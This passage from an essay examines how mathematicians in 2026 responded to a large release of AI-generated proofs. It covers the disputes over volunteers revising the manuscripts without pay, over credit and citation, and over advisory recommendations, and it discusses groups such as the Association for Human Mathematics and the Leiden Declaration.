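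In *Mathematics of the Future*, published on 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect the profession to make a similar shift away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and lists of publications. The tasks they see for mathematicians who use AI include interpreting the models' output and repairing the existing literature. They also recommend that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, because a paper is no longer decisive evidence of its author's ability. Someone who had revised a manuscript properly should do well in such an examination, even without being named as an author.

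### Open models and a shared library

Tao revised the manuscript with a commercial model that only Anthropic can inspect or change. SAIR Foundation's *Open Models for Mathematics* describes a plan for alternatives, also under the name Math 2.0. The foundation wants mathematicians to decide how its models are trained and tested. In the first phase, the models would help with everyday work such as understanding difficult arguments, checking references and writing proofs in Lean. Anyone would be able to download and run them, and the foundation promises to train them on users' data only with explicit consent.

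A reviewer in oai-math-revised has to do these tasks. An open model would also let other researchers repeat a check with exactly the same system, even after a company had withdrawn or replaced its commercial model. It is unclear whether an open model would be good enough, since the models that wrote and simplified the Landau–Siegel proof all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kunal Marwaha wants to go further and reorganise all mathematical knowledge. Alonso (2026), in *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»*, summarises the plan, which Marwaha published on 23 October. A broad coalition of mathematicians would use language models to translate existing knowledge into Lean. The translation would show which results depend on which others, and the coalition would divide this network into parts that people can study separately.

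Such a network could help with one of the manuscripts' main faults. If a lemma in a new proof was already in the library, a computer might find it there, and the author could cite the earlier source. But people would still have to write something like Sanderson's motivated explanations to show why anyone thought of the lemma.

### MathHelm

A revision has to be good enough to replace the original text, which is hard to achieve after reading only part of a paper. MathHelm (2026) is a forum for smaller contributions. Seven mathematicians from China, the United States and Spain, led by Xinyi Yuan of Peking University, introduced it on Tao's blog on 13 November.

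They had found the 722 manuscripts interesting but intimidating. They could not quickly assess most of the arguments on their own, hesitated to comment before they felt sure, and sometimes did not know whom to ask. Useful comments were already appearing online but were scattered and easy to miss.

On MathHelm, readers can ask about a single step, explain an idea, point out that a result is already known or upload their own notes as PDFs, without having to give a verdict on a whole paper. The forum covers the OpenAI release and similar AI-generated papers. Its founders ask researchers to register under their real names, which makes it easier to judge how much to trust a comment on a specialised proof.

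The two projects could easily help each other. If a commenter on MathHelm identifies a missing citation, a volunteer at oai-math-revised can add it without searching the literature again.

MathHelm's founders take no position for or against AI, but their policy forbids any organisation to train AI models on the discussions. They also say that mathematicians have "no obligation to check AI-generated papers", but that if mathematicians happen to read part of one, their observations may be useful to everyone else.

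## The argument over repairing a company's proofs

The argument over oai-math-revised was about whether mathematicians should work unpaid for OpenAI, rewriting manuscripts that its model had written. Both sides accepted that the manuscripts needed rewriting. The argument broke out in the comments under the 24 October notice on Tao's blog, but mathematicians had been making similar complaints since August.

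### The author's job

Lior Silberman, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, argued in the comments that citations and clear proofs are the author's job. He said a company should pay if it wants other people to supply them.

Huiberts had already explained why fixing a badly explained proof is the author's job. Whoever proves a theorem gets the opportunity to publish a paper on it and takes on the duties that come with publishing. Journals and conferences normally enforce these duties. If a paper is badly explained, a journal asks for revisions and a conference rejects it, so the ideas stay out of the accepted literature until the author fixes the exposition. OpenAI published its manuscripts in its own repository, where no editor could require revisions.

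DePue's *Cited by AGI* counts 16,576 references in the 722 manuscripts, or about 23 each, to work by 9,399 people. Tao's work appears 103 times and Barry Simon's 51 times. These counts don't show whether a paper credits the right source for a particular idea, which is what Moshkovitz and others complained about.

OpenAI had also heard this complaint before. On 3 August, Steve Miller of Yeshiva University looked at the ten results the company had just announced. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) wrote that OpenAI "seriously underperforms" in citing earlier work, and that he had tried to tell the company so. The October manuscripts had the same fault.

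OpenAI's manuscripts already contain the theorems, so a mathematician who explains one properly can no longer be the first to prove it. Huiberts makes this point about people who use ChatGPT for research. Some of them had already found results that are in the release and were still writing them up. They would have taken responsibility for explaining their proofs, but OpenAI published first without doing so. This weakens the defense that the manuscripts are raw data, like the images an observatory can publish and leave to astronomers without neglecting its duties. An astronomer who finds a comet in those images still gets the credit.

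Silberman is therefore right about whose job it was. His demand for payment is harder to judge, because OpenAI had promised money nine days before the notice appeared.

### OpenAI's answers

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity with no connection to Barry Simon, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI. According to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), OpenAI is giving $5 million plus models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude, so it is giving less cash. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to the mathematicians' anger.

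With its pledge, OpenAI goes some way towards accepting Silberman's principle. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the money as funding for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. But 新智元 reports that the Simons Foundation will spend it on workshops, conferences and similar activities. A workshop grant typically pays for travel and meetings, not for the week a volunteer spends rewriting a manuscript at home. Nellore and colleagues offered no payment in their notice either.

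The $15 million is also small for the task. At theHigherGeometer's rate of about $1,000 a day, spending a month (20 working days) on each of the 719 manuscripts would cost about $14 million.

OpenAI's other answer, in its announcement on 6 October, was that it had been consulting the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and had "drawn on their advice" (reproduced in Marcus, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, 2026). The whole release came from an internal model, and the next day the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) pointed out that the group had begun its advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on such models.

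The group published its recommendations on 29 September, according to *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By then OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 problems, so the advice came too late for those. But the nine-page paper on Landau–Siegel zeros is dated 1 October and another manuscript 5 October. These may be only the dates of the write-ups, but OpenAI still went on preparing the model's results for publication after its advisers had objected to how it was getting them.

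The group also asked companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, and to disclose the model's name, the prompts, the computing costs and the failures. OpenAI gave an average computing cost but not the model's name. Marcus complained on 7 October that nobody outside the company knew the failure rate. The later figure of about 4,000 attempted problems allowed a rough estimate. A list of the failures would be more useful, since mathematicians could check whether the model had tried Simon's Problem 8, for example.

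The phrase "drawn on their advice" is probably accurate, since a company can draw on some recommendations without following all of them, but it is a poor defence against the charge that OpenAI ignored the main recommendation.

### Improved proofs as training data

Another commenter warned that the improved proofs would be used to train the next model. Any AI company can copy a public repository, and language models learn to write from examples, so the volunteers would be improving a commercial product without pay.

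But every mathematician who posts a preprint takes the same risk, and the only sure way to avoid it would be to stop publishing. Banks, Kerr and Granville all published clear accounts of the Landau–Siegel proof where companies can read them. A few hundred rewritten papers would add very little to the mathematical literature already online.

But unlike a preprint, a GitHub repository of revisions keeps the old text, the new text and the reviewers' comments on each change. A company could use these to train a model to turn its own style of bad proof into a good one. Examples of expert correction are expensive to buy, and even a few hundred would be useful, so the commenter's warning is more serious for oai-math-revised than for ordinary papers.

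Whether this would be bad depends on why one objects to the volunteers' work. If the next model writes clear proofs with proper citations, mathematicians will have less to repair, and anyone who mainly wants readable papers should welcome that. Someone who objects to working for OpenAI without pay should not, but payment would largely resolve that objection, as it would Silberman's. Only people who don't want the models to improve at all would still object if the volunteers were paid.

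MathHelm's founders tried to avoid the problem by forbidding anyone to train models on its discussions, but such rules can be hard to enforce. Huiberts's *Community and Company*, an earlier version of the essay on Tao's blog, compares the mathematicians' situation with a dispute at speedrun.com, a website where people post their times for finishing video games. The players had built the database themselves, under a licence that let others reuse it. The site then refused to distribute it on those terms, and the players had to look for somewhere else to host their leaderboards. Mathematicians can keep copies of oai-math-revised, which would preserve the text if GitHub withdrew it but would not stop a company from training on it.

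### Why readable versions matter

Defenders of oai-math-revised replied that mathematicians need readable versions of the proofs, regardless of who made them hard to read. They argued that knowing OpenAI should have explained a lemma doesn't help a student who wants to use it next month.

The mathematician Henry Cohn had published the fullest argument for this need, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), three weeks before the release. Technical debt is a programming term for the extra work that hurried code leaves for later, when somebody has to change it and cannot tell how it works. The debt grows as more programs depend on the code. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are a small example, since two of them depended on a construction from the third.

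Cohn argues that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and that answers alone are less useful than outsiders imagine. People who lack the understanding usually don't know which question to ask, so they don't get the answer that would have helped them most. Understanding also doesn't spread automatically, because the discoverer may have to do a lot of work to write the idea down usefully, and other mathematicians then have to work through it themselves.

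Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and a + b. He has not studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even if it is, it has had little influence, because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully. He concludes that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

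OpenAI's proofs can also be impenetrable. According to 新智元, Justin Solomon of MIT said in a podcast that he gave up on the company's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. 王 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩x邓煜重磅采访* that Tao compared the company's proofs to synthetic food without nourishment. The article is sensational in tone and gives Tao's words in Chinese, but the comparison fits what he said about proof and understanding in his Caltech lecture.

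The Landau–Siegel manuscript shows that Cohn's conclusion is too strong for at least some badly written proofs. Banks had worked through the manuscript within five days of its release, and others soon simplified the proof and improved the constant. They could do so because it contained a correct and original idea. But the manuscript was only nine pages long and about a famous problem, so it attracted experts at once. Experts may take years to get to a 200-page manuscript on a less popular question, and volunteers could do the most good on such papers.

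Free repairs could give OpenAI less reason to write better papers, which would be a good argument for a boycott if the company needed mathematicians to read them. Huiberts doesn't think it does. She calls the manuscripts "exhaust fumes" from OpenAI's internal benchmarking, the tests it uses to measure its models. If she is right, OpenAI already has what it wanted from the manuscripts, and leaving them unreadable would mainly hurt mathematicians.

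The defenders are therefore right that the revisions are worth having, but Silberman can agree and still ask why OpenAI isn't paying for the work.

### Little credit for clear writing

Cohn says nobody enjoys this work partly because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when the person who polishes it understands it better. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

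Huiberts gives a more encouraging example from her own career, a paper she wrote with a colleague on smoothed analysis, which studies how fast an algorithm runs when small random errors disturb its input. They proved better bounds, but mostly with known ideas, and she thinks the paper's real contribution was being nice to read. It is still her most visible work and gets more citations a year than later papers that built on it. But she adds that without the better bounds, they could hardly have justified the time they spent on the writing.

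Similarly, Banks, Guo and Granville each had a new result to publish, because their accounts of the Landau–Siegel proof also contained new constants. A volunteer who only makes OpenAI's text clearer has no such result. The notice about oai-math-revised nevertheless invited students and postdoctoral researchers, who particularly need publications.

### Junior researchers

Some junior researchers had already lost a publication because of the release. Tao said in an interview published on 15 October that it had disrupted their projects, and that mathematicians working on the same problems had received no advance notice. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that he had looked at about ten of the papers. He found a few of the ideas inventive but much of the collection difficult to understand.

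Tao is mainly concerned about problems of moderate difficulty. Students and postdocs learn to do research by working on them, and show future employers what they can do by solving them. A model that solves hundreds of these problems at once takes away both opportunities. According to 王, Tao called this "dynamite fishing", after a method that kills young fish along with the catch.

Older researchers can also lose a problem they have worked on. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who found that the release appeared to contain a proof of a problem he had enjoyed working on. "I spent thousands of hours on that problem," Boggan wrote, and hearing that it was solved made him sad.

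Mathematicians have always risked being overtaken by a colleague, and Cohn describes a case in which he was glad of it. Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal after solving a problem he had worked on for many years, how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution taught him a lot and opened up new work he could contribute to. Within a week, the two of them and three others had used her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

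The comparison does not help OpenAI much. Cohn benefited because he could understand Viazovska's proof, whereas a student who loses a problem to an unreadable manuscript gets neither the theorem nor a new method. Cohn was also an established researcher with other projects, while a doctoral student may have only one problem and a year left.

In its notice of 21 September, OpenAI described internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare. But the total it gave for solved problems does not help a student who needs to know whether a particular problem is among them. A private message a few months before publication would have let some students finish their own proofs and others choose a different topic. Even then, students could no longer have treated the problem as open, because they would have known that someone else had solved it.

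Tao also fears that researchers will stop telling each other which questions they hope to pursue. This would do lasting damage, since mathematicians publish lists of open problems to help one another. Cohn describes an informal exchange in which whoever solves a listed problem helps others understand the solution and, if possible, poses new problems in return. If companies take the problems and return only answers, people have less reason to share new ones. The release has already affected which problems mathematicians choose. Becker and Yang returned to Simon's conjecture partly because OpenAI had left it alone.

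A student whose problem OpenAI's model solved would be one of the best people to revise the manuscript, because they would know the literature and the obstacles in detail. But revising it would not replace the publication the student lost.

### Who answers for a revised paper

Tao's revision combines text by an OpenAI model with changes that he drafted with Claude and then checked. OpenAI did not approve the new text, and Tao did not claim the theorem, so if a reader finds a false lemma, it is unclear who has to correct it, even though the repository's history will show where the mistake came from.

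Huiberts argues that responsibility comes with the opportunity to publish, so an expert who prompts a model for a proof must answer for it like any other author. Becker and Yang accepted this rule when they took full responsibility for their theorem. The rule works less well for a revision of OpenAI's manuscript, because OpenAI remains the author but has left most of the explaining to others.

In May, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested in a comment that the rule itself might become outdated. The reader wrote that authors' names on papers serve several purposes, and that these may no longer make sense once new results are easy to produce and verify. The present publication system is also fairly recent, and mathematicians in Gauss's time often didn't publish.

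Lean makes part of this plausible, because nobody needs to trust an author about a proof that a computer has checked. But somebody still has to take responsibility for the citations and explanations, and it is difficult to ask a company about them when it locks the comments on its repository.

The contributors could solve much of this by adding a short statement to each revision listing who changed what, with which model, and which parts they checked. Each volunteer would then be responsible for the parts under their name, and OpenAI for the rest. Volunteers would also get some of the credit they don't receive in the author line. But OpenAI would still not have to respond to questions about its part.

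### The place of Claude in the dispute

Silberman objects to OpenAI getting the work for free, not to Tao's use of Claude. The objection would apply equally if Tao had typed every word of the revision himself. The warning about training data also concerns what companies do with a finished text, whichever tool the volunteer used to write it. Press summaries nonetheless gave the impression that mathematicians were angry at Tao for using Claude.

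The longer essays don't reject AI as a tool either. Huiberts writes that she won't judge companies for testing models on open problems if they find it productive. She objects to OpenAI publishing the output in such a poor state. Cohn accepts that a model's solution may contain new and important ideas. 吕 reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University thinks AI could help researchers explore problems that used to be too hard, but that companies should publish in a way that lets other mathematicians check, understand and continue the work.

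Members of the Association for Human Mathematics do have a reason to object to Claude itself, since they promise not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. The Yicai article may have encouraged readers to confuse their position with Tao's. Its headline says Tao criticised OpenAI by name, but the criticism came from the association's statement, which he posted on his blog as a guest contribution. In a note above the statement, Tao mentions that the post was converted from another file format with AI.

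## The mathematicians who refuse AI, and their critics

Everyone who joins the Association for Human Mathematics publicly promises not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". Members also promise not to publish mathematical texts "generated by AI models", including papers, books, reviews, referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials.

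Neither promise prevents a member from asking ChatGPT for a proof. Members who want to give that up too can make a further commitment and join the AI-free caucus. They "do not use AI models in a research capacity", which means they look for proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting an AI tool.

In their announcement of 12 September, the founders of the Association for Human Mathematics summarised the promise about companies as a promise "not to work for AI companies". The full wording is broader, and a mathematician who advises OpenAI without pay would also break the promise. Members also agree to tell their collaborators about the commitments.

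AHM grew by a quarter between early October and 21 October, when Actu Alt Plus reported 1,008 members, but the caucus's share fell only from 66% to 65%. On 23 October the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 made the same mistake as Developpez.com, reporting in *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026) that more than a thousand mathematicians had promised not to use generative AI in their research.

The article is more useful on why people joined. Members described mathematics as a craft that takes long practice, and said hard thinking and the satisfaction of finishing were part of it. Many did not want to stop thinking and leave their work to a machine. They also refused to publish results they could not fully understand and verify themselves.

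Actu Alt Plus points out that membership is a public signature, and no journal or university enforces it. AHM has to rely on its members' honesty because nobody can tell from a finished proof whether its author prompted a model.

### What a member could have done

Going by the wording of the commitments, the rules for some of the activities in this story are as follows.

| Activity | Ordinary member | Caucus member |
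|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof with ChatGPT and writing the paper oneself | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Publishing passages that ChatGPT wrote | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Submitting a referee report that an AI wrote | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Drafting a revision of an OpenAI manuscript with Claude | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Writing a new account of OpenAI's proof without AI | Allowed | Allowed |
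| Advising OpenAI without pay | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A caucus member could not have produced the disproof of Simon's conjecture as Becker and Yang did, but an ordinary member could have asked ChatGPT everything they asked it. Discussing a conjecture with ChatGPT presumably doesn't count as providing a company with "mathematical knowledge", because if it did, no member could use ChatGPT for research and the caucus's extra promise would be pointless.

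The difficulty is the writing, because ChatGPT also helped to edit the final version. A member could still call the paper their own writing if ChatGPT only pointed out typos and unclear sentences, but that would be harder to defend if it supplied new sentences. The commitment doesn't specify how much editing is too much, and AHM refers questions about membership to a separate FAQ.

Tao drafted his pull requests with Claude Code, which no member could have done. Even if a member had typed every change by hand, much of the revised text would still be AI-generated, because OpenAI's model wrote the original manuscript. A member might argue, though, that correcting someone else's paper is different from publishing it.

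The promise about companies probably does not rule out such a revision, because OpenAI did not commission oai-math-revised. Anyone who agrees with Silberman that the volunteers are doing OpenAI's job for free might read the promise more strictly. A member could avoid both problems by writing a separate paper about the theorem. Someone outside the caucus could also ask a model to explain the proof first, as Kerr does, provided they then wrote the paper themselves.

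### The statement of 7 October

AHM responded to the OpenAI release within a day. Its communications working group noted in *Statements* (2026) that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over plagiarism, copyright and trademarks. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the group wrote. It accused the company of ignoring its advisers' main point and so showing "total disregard for the norms of scientific research".

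The working group also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics. It argued that mathematicians have their own idea of progress, based on the history and needs of their field. It called the release of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI but asked nothing of the company itself. AHM's own members had already promised not to work with OpenAI.

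The statement is four paragraphs long, and AHM gives fuller reasons on its home page. It argues that mathematicians develop their expertise through writing and careful thinking, so automating the production of mathematics undermines the foundations of the field. It also says that students are losing chances to understand mathematics deeply and that journals face a surge in submissions with AI co-authors. AHM accuses AI companies of using mathematics to advertise their products regardless of the harm to the discipline, and it does not want to be complicit in the industry's effects on society and the environment.

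Better writing would address much of what Huiberts complained about, but most of AHM's objections would remain even if OpenAI's manuscripts were clear and cited all the right papers.

### What OpenAI's advisers had recommended

The advisers in AHM's statement are the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which resulted from an earlier protest. On 11 September, the day before AHM's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and mathematics, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form AGMAI as an independent group instead and invited others to join.

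AGMAI's members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions, according to its *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public except confidentiality requirements. But they do advise OpenAI, and AHM's members promise not to provide consultation. Read literally, that promise would bar AHM members from joining AGMAI, whose advice AHM accused OpenAI of ignoring.

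AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the OpenAI release. They begin, as AHM said, with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. OpenAI does not seem to have stopped. The physicist Matt Strassler writes, in a post on the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), that the company announced three more big results on 26 October.

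But AGMAI also recommended that companies release any significant results they do produce "as soon as possible", provided they do it responsibly. Even if OpenAI had stopped testing on the day the advice appeared, it would have had to publish the results it already had. AHM was right that OpenAI had disregarded the request to stop, but the advisers wanted such results published.

AHM would have had a stronger case if it had compared the release with the detailed recommendations. AGMAI wanted companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even when a model had found the ideas independently. It also wanted them to have each proof rewritten in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction. It thought models could already do much of this, and said companies should not leave it for mathematicians. Silberman made the same argument about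 oai-math-revised.

The recommendations also called for a repository that no AI company controls, preferably one where readers can comment on the papers. OpenAI used its own repository and soon closed it to outside comments. AGMAI asked for a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, and OpenAI supplied ten summaries.

OpenAI did better on funding. AGMAI wanted AI companies to pay for understanding their results, but to let existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money. OpenAI's $5 million for the Simons Foundation fits this, although AGMAI did not want to leave the exposition to the people such a fund might support.

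### Aaronson's reply and other objections

Scott Aaronson answered AHM on 9 October in an update to his blog post about the release. He wrote that AHM's members "speak for themselves, not for the math community as a whole". That is true, and AHM's sentence about what mathematicians had not asked for went further than a list of about a thousand people can support. But the declaration by the Fields medallists shows that others shared AHM's alarm.

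Aaronson's other reply to that sentence was a joke about Srinivasa Ramanujan, who in 1913 sent pages of formulas from India to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Aaronson imagined Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all these bizarre identities. The point was that a new result can be valuable whether or not anyone wanted it. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians would do new and sometimes practical things with the ideas once they understood them.

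The comparison with Ramanujan refutes the sentence, but it is a weaker defence of the way OpenAI published. Ramanujan worked with Hardy in Cambridge for about five years from 1914, so Hardy could ask him what he meant, whereas mathematicians reading the Unique Games manuscript have no such author to ask.

Aaronson also called it "totally untenable" to say that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their open problems with AI. He saw no argument that holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He wrote that anyone may try to solve open problems, "even a hated corporation", and that nobody could enforce a ban once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription could solve them.

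AHM had not asked for such a ban. AGMAI's request comes closer, but it covers only models that outsiders cannot use, and AGMAI made it because access is unequal. Becker and Yang used the public ChatGPT, so the request would not have affected them. Capucci (2026) welcomed AGMAI's later remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. AHM would be unlikely to see that as help, since it wants to keep companies out of mathematics.

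Three days after AHM's announcement, the mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom argued in *AI and Mathematical Research* that blanket bans would not stop the use of AI for long and might lead people to hide it. This is a good argument against a university or journal forbidding AI altogether, but a weaker one against AHM's commitments, which are voluntary and in most cases still allow members to use AI in finding a proof.

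András Juhász of the University of Oxford raised a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He shares the fear for mathematicians' jobs but thinks many public statements confuse that concern with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

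AHM and Juhász both want people to understand mathematics, but they disagree about whether people can learn to do so if machines solve the problems first. AHM argues that expertise comes from the work itself, and Tao similarly worries that students will lose problems of moderate difficulty. But students also learn a great deal from problems that other people solved long ago, and neither side has much evidence yet on how much students need unsolved ones.

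An anonymous early-career researcher put the objection more bluntly in an October essay that also appears on Planet Musings. The researcher wrote that the "obvious flaw of the AHM" is that someone who has to choose between using AI and letting their family starve will use AI. The researcher was on the tenure track and had solved so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that ten papers in one semester seemed possible. The researcher thought publishing them all would be "clearly wrong", yet the usual standards for tenure reward doing so.

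An ordinary member of AHM could still have found those proofs with GPT Pro, but would have had to write all ten papers without it. The objection is much stronger against the caucus, whose members compete for jobs with people who can give a model an open problem and get a proof the same day. The caucus's promise carries little risk for a tenured professor but could end a postdoc's career.

### Tao's blog

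Tao published AHM's statement on his blog the day it came out, as a guest post to which he added no endorsement. Less than three weeks later, he was using Claude to revise one of the manuscripts that AHM had condemned. Since he had not endorsed the statement in the post, this was not necessarily a change of mind or hypocrisy.

Tao hosts posts on his blog from groups that disagree with one another. AGMAI announced its work advising OpenAI there, and AHM later used the blog to urge mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Then the founders of oai-math-revised appealed there for volunteers to improve OpenAI's papers. Tao cannot have agreed with all of them. He evidently thought his readers should know about each proposal, but they have to look elsewhere for his own opinion.

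He shares some of AHM's concerns. 快科技 reports his warning that producing results this way and throwing them at mathematicians in bulk could damage the foundations of the subject. But his revision shows that he disagrees with AHM about the remedy, since he was willing to work on the manuscripts and to use a commercial model on them.

Tao's note about converting AHM's text with AI also appears above AGMAI's announcement, so he seems to prepare guest posts this way. The wording of AHM's text matches the statement on its own site. Even by AHM's rules, changing a file's format does not make its contents AI-generated.

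### The Leiden Declaration and the Harvard summit

Mathematicians had begun to organise well before the OpenAI release. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025 and appeared on 2 June 2026. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the drafters published the 11-page declaration only once they had all agreed on the text. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main international organisation, endorsed it.

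Michael Harris of Columbia University was one of the drafters. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he wrote that optimists and pessimists alike worried about industry publicity, which the media often repeated uncritically. They feared it misrepresented mathematics, whose main goal is to expand human understanding.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* leaves mathematicians free to decide whether and how to use AI, and asks them to take responsibility for the future of their discipline. It also makes recommendations to institutions, governments and industry. One of its values is that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Becker and Yang met that standard while using ChatGPT heavily, but OpenAI's manuscripts fit it poorly because they name no person as an author.

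Another of its values is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. But Moshkovitz needed GPT-6 Astra's help with the Unique Games manuscript. A proof can therefore be public, and even checked in Lean, while some of the best-qualified readers need the company's product to follow it.

Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, told Scientific American that AI "can be extremely useful and helpful" if people use it responsibly. But she thought this was becoming a small part of the picture compared with "the huge mess around it". Journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

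The Leiden Declaration has 4,440 signatories, more than four times as many people as AHM had on 21 October. This does not prove that mathematicians prefer its approach, because signing it requires much less than joining AHM. A signatory can still use ChatGPT every day, or even take a job at OpenAI. *Mathematicians need to act* calls many of the declaration's statements "intelligent and unobjectionable" but argues that it does not go far enough. AHM's commitments go further by requiring members to give something up.

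In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. The organisers' post on Planet Musings lists five working groups, on evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration between universities and AI companies. AHM's members could not take part in much of that collaboration without breaking their promise.

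The organisers' most immediate advice was for mathematics departments to adopt the suggestions on review and hiring that they could act on at once, and to start rethinking how they evaluate research in the longer term. The organisers admitted this might mean more work for faculty for a while, but thought it necessary for the sake of students and young colleagues.

AHM and the Harvard organisers may want similar things on hiring. AHM has working groups on hiring, teaching and journal policies, and both groups have reason to stop departments from rewarding researchers simply for the number of papers they write. That change would help the anonymous researcher with ten possible papers. It would also make the caucus's promise easier for a postdoc to keep, because they would no longer have to match the output of colleagues who use AI.
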